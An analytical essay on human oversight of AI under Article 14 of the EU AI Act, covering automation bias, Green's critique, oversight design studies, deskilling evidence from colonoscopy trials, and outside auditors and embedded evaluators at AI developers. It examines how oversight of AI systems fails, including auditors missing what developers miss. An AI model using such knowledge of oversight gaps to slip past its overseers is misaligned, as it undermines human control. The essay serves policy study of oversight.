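European law relies on disclosure to prepare the people who oversee AI, but developers can disclose only what they know. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems will have to enable overseers to understand what those systems can and cannot do. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, law enforcement and some medical devices. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

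### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when deployers use a system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

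The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly |
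| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar |

The last paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Deployers may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. National or EU lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

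Four of the five clauses in the table concern the system or the power to stop it, and only the one on automation bias concerns the overseer's own fallibility. That clause describes a general human tendency. A radiologist can know that people trust software too much without knowing which tumours she herself overlooks. Raters in the DeepMind experiment read a warning that the AI's help could be misleading, but it did little to stop them from relying on that help too much. Another article of the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, but Article 14 requires no figure for how many of the system's errors its overseers catch.

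*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider cannot control, for example, how many scans a hospital expects a radiologist to review in an hour. The paper also predicts that the duty of awareness will be hard to enforce. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong answer.

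Manheim and Homewood say that the Act's claim that oversight works is "asserted without evidence", and that the Act leaves standards bodies to work out what would make oversight meaningful.

### Later dates and a weaker duty to train

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

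The Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. It does not change the wording of Article 14 but could narrow where the article applies. The European Commission may limit the duty for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well, and has until August 2027 to specify them. Machinery will move to separate rules, which must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

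A broader duty to make staff literate in AI already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and that it placed an extra burden on smaller businesses.

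The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations need neither standardised training nor certificates. It recommends that they record the training and who took part, and regularly evaluate whether the training met its goals. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. An attendance record would not show whether staff can find an AI's errors. Their own opinion of their literacy would not show this either, because people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more in an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues.

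### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight assigned to them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency can point to the official who approves each decision, and blame that official when the decision is wrong.

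In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter says that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about an AI system once somebody is looking over its decisions.

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

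In a hypothetical case, a welfare office uses an algorithm that decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Officials correct 20 of the wrong decisions but also overturn 70 of the right ones, so errors double to 100. The office might satisfy Article 14, because its officials have read about the system's limits, know about automation bias and can override any decision. Under Green's proposal, the office would have had to test the officials first, on claims that specialists had already decided with care, and the test would have shown that the officials added more errors than they corrected.

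The evidence does not support the strongest version of Green's claim, that people cannot oversee AI at all. In the DeepMind experiment, people with no special training improved on an AI fact-checker's verdicts when they decided only the cases where its confidence was low. Bad oversight may also be better than letting the algorithm decide alone or going back to officials who make more mistakes without it. Public review depends on the evidence the agency supplies, so reviewers could approve a test that left out important cases, much as the FAA approved Boeing's outdated assessment.

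### Designing oversight that can work

Other researchers treat poor oversight as a design problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, which holds that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own actions (she is not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The paper does not answer Green directly.

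Article 14 covers only part of this list. The clauses on overriding and stopping the system give overseers the power, and those on understanding and interpreting it should give them some of the knowledge. None of them deals with tiredness or motivation, which depend mostly on the deployer.

Faas and colleagues ran four workshops with groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look for undeserved marks, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some preferred the tests that were easy and pleasant to mark.

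The workshops led to 12 recommendations for designing overseers' screens and tasks. These are based on what participants wanted and on theories of job satisfaction, so they are not evidence that the new designs would help overseers catch more errors. An overseer who concentrates on the easy tests may enjoy the work more and find fewer mistakes. An employer could compare the designs by planting errors in the marking and counting how many of them overseers catch with each one.

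Green could accept such a test, because it would supply the evidence he wants agencies to produce. But he would keep the system out of use until the test has succeeded, whereas a provider can satisfy Article 14 without measuring how many errors overseers catch.

### Losing skill by reviewing

Even a successful test could go out of date. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 article published by the World Economic Forum, argues that reviewing an AI's work weakens the skill that reviewing requires. People keep their expertise by practising, and they practise less once an AI does the work. A better AI takes over more of the work, so overseers become less able to catch its mistakes as it improves. The article gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and asks when she would lose the ability to sense that a clause had been deliberately left out.

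This gap would be particularly hard to notice. The lawyer remembers drafting hundreds of contracts, so she has good reason to consider herself an expert, and she would not learn from approving drafts every day that she has become worse at writing them. Her employer would see the same qualifications on her file.

The article offers little direct evidence that this happens. It cites AI models' rising benchmark scores, which don't show that people have declined. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation misled them, although they had the information to catch the problem. Those pilots trusted the automation too much, which is different from having lost the skill to fly.

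Its main remedies are to require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and to have them regularly work without it, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Regular work without the AI would also give an employer something to measure.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights suspicious tissue can raise this rate while it is switched on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

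*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors used to working with AI performed without it. The study used records of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

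Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the decline. After AI was introduced, the doctors performed about 648 examinations without it, or roughly 34 each. A doctor whose detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% would have found adenomas in about eight of those 34 patients instead of ten. The researchers could see the change only by combining all the doctors' records.

The study compared two periods and had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates, but chance could produce this pattern, because an unusually high rate in one period is likely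 to be followed by a lower one.

A lower detection rate can mean that doctors overlooked more adenomas or that fewer patients had any. To tell which, a second doctor would have to examine the same patients again.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

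| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their detection rate was higher afterwards mostly because the doctors who already found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Between the first and last phases, the rate fell for six of the 13 doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

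Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary, or the decline in the Polish doctors' performance may have had little to do with AI. The Norwegian trial cannot rule out a small lasting loss, partly because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A better test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and compare how well doctors there and at the other centres work without it.

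Neither study very directly tests the worry about reviewing. The doctors still held the camera and searched the bowel themselves while software pointed things out. The lawyer who no longer drafts anything has given up much more of her practice, so she might lose more skill than they did. Her work also has no detection rate that would reveal the loss.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outsiders might notice gaps that insiders cannot see in their own understanding. Illinois has chosen annual independent audits of AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Anthropic took a first step in October by giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff.

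An annual audit would often come late. If problems arise at a steady rate, they will wait an average of six months for the next audit, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. What the auditor examines matters more than the timing. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its written safety plan can catch a skipped test, but not a danger that the plan leaves out. An auditor who only read documents would also have shared Anthropic's mistaken belief that its test machines were offline.

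Embedded evaluators can follow changes as they happen and ask engineers about things that aren't documented. They could also examine how a developer monitors its models internally, which METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot do. But six people cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will have to choose which to read or rely on AI to read for them. If they use the developer's own models and search tools, they may miss what the developer missed. They also depend on a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw or narrow more easily than it can avoid a legal requirement.

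Outsiders can help even before they find anything. Anthropic's staff discovered a break-in that their own search had missed while they were preparing material for METR. But adding outsiders will not help if they share the insiders' ignorance, because Manheim and Homewood's point about repeated review applies to them too. An evaluator is most useful if she knows something the developer's staff do not, or checks something they have taken for granted. Access also matters, as suggested by the failure of the team that had only chat access in Anthropic's auditing game.

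Developers and regulators could test auditors, like other overseers, by planting faults for them to find. An auditor who missed all of them could still write a favourable report in good faith.
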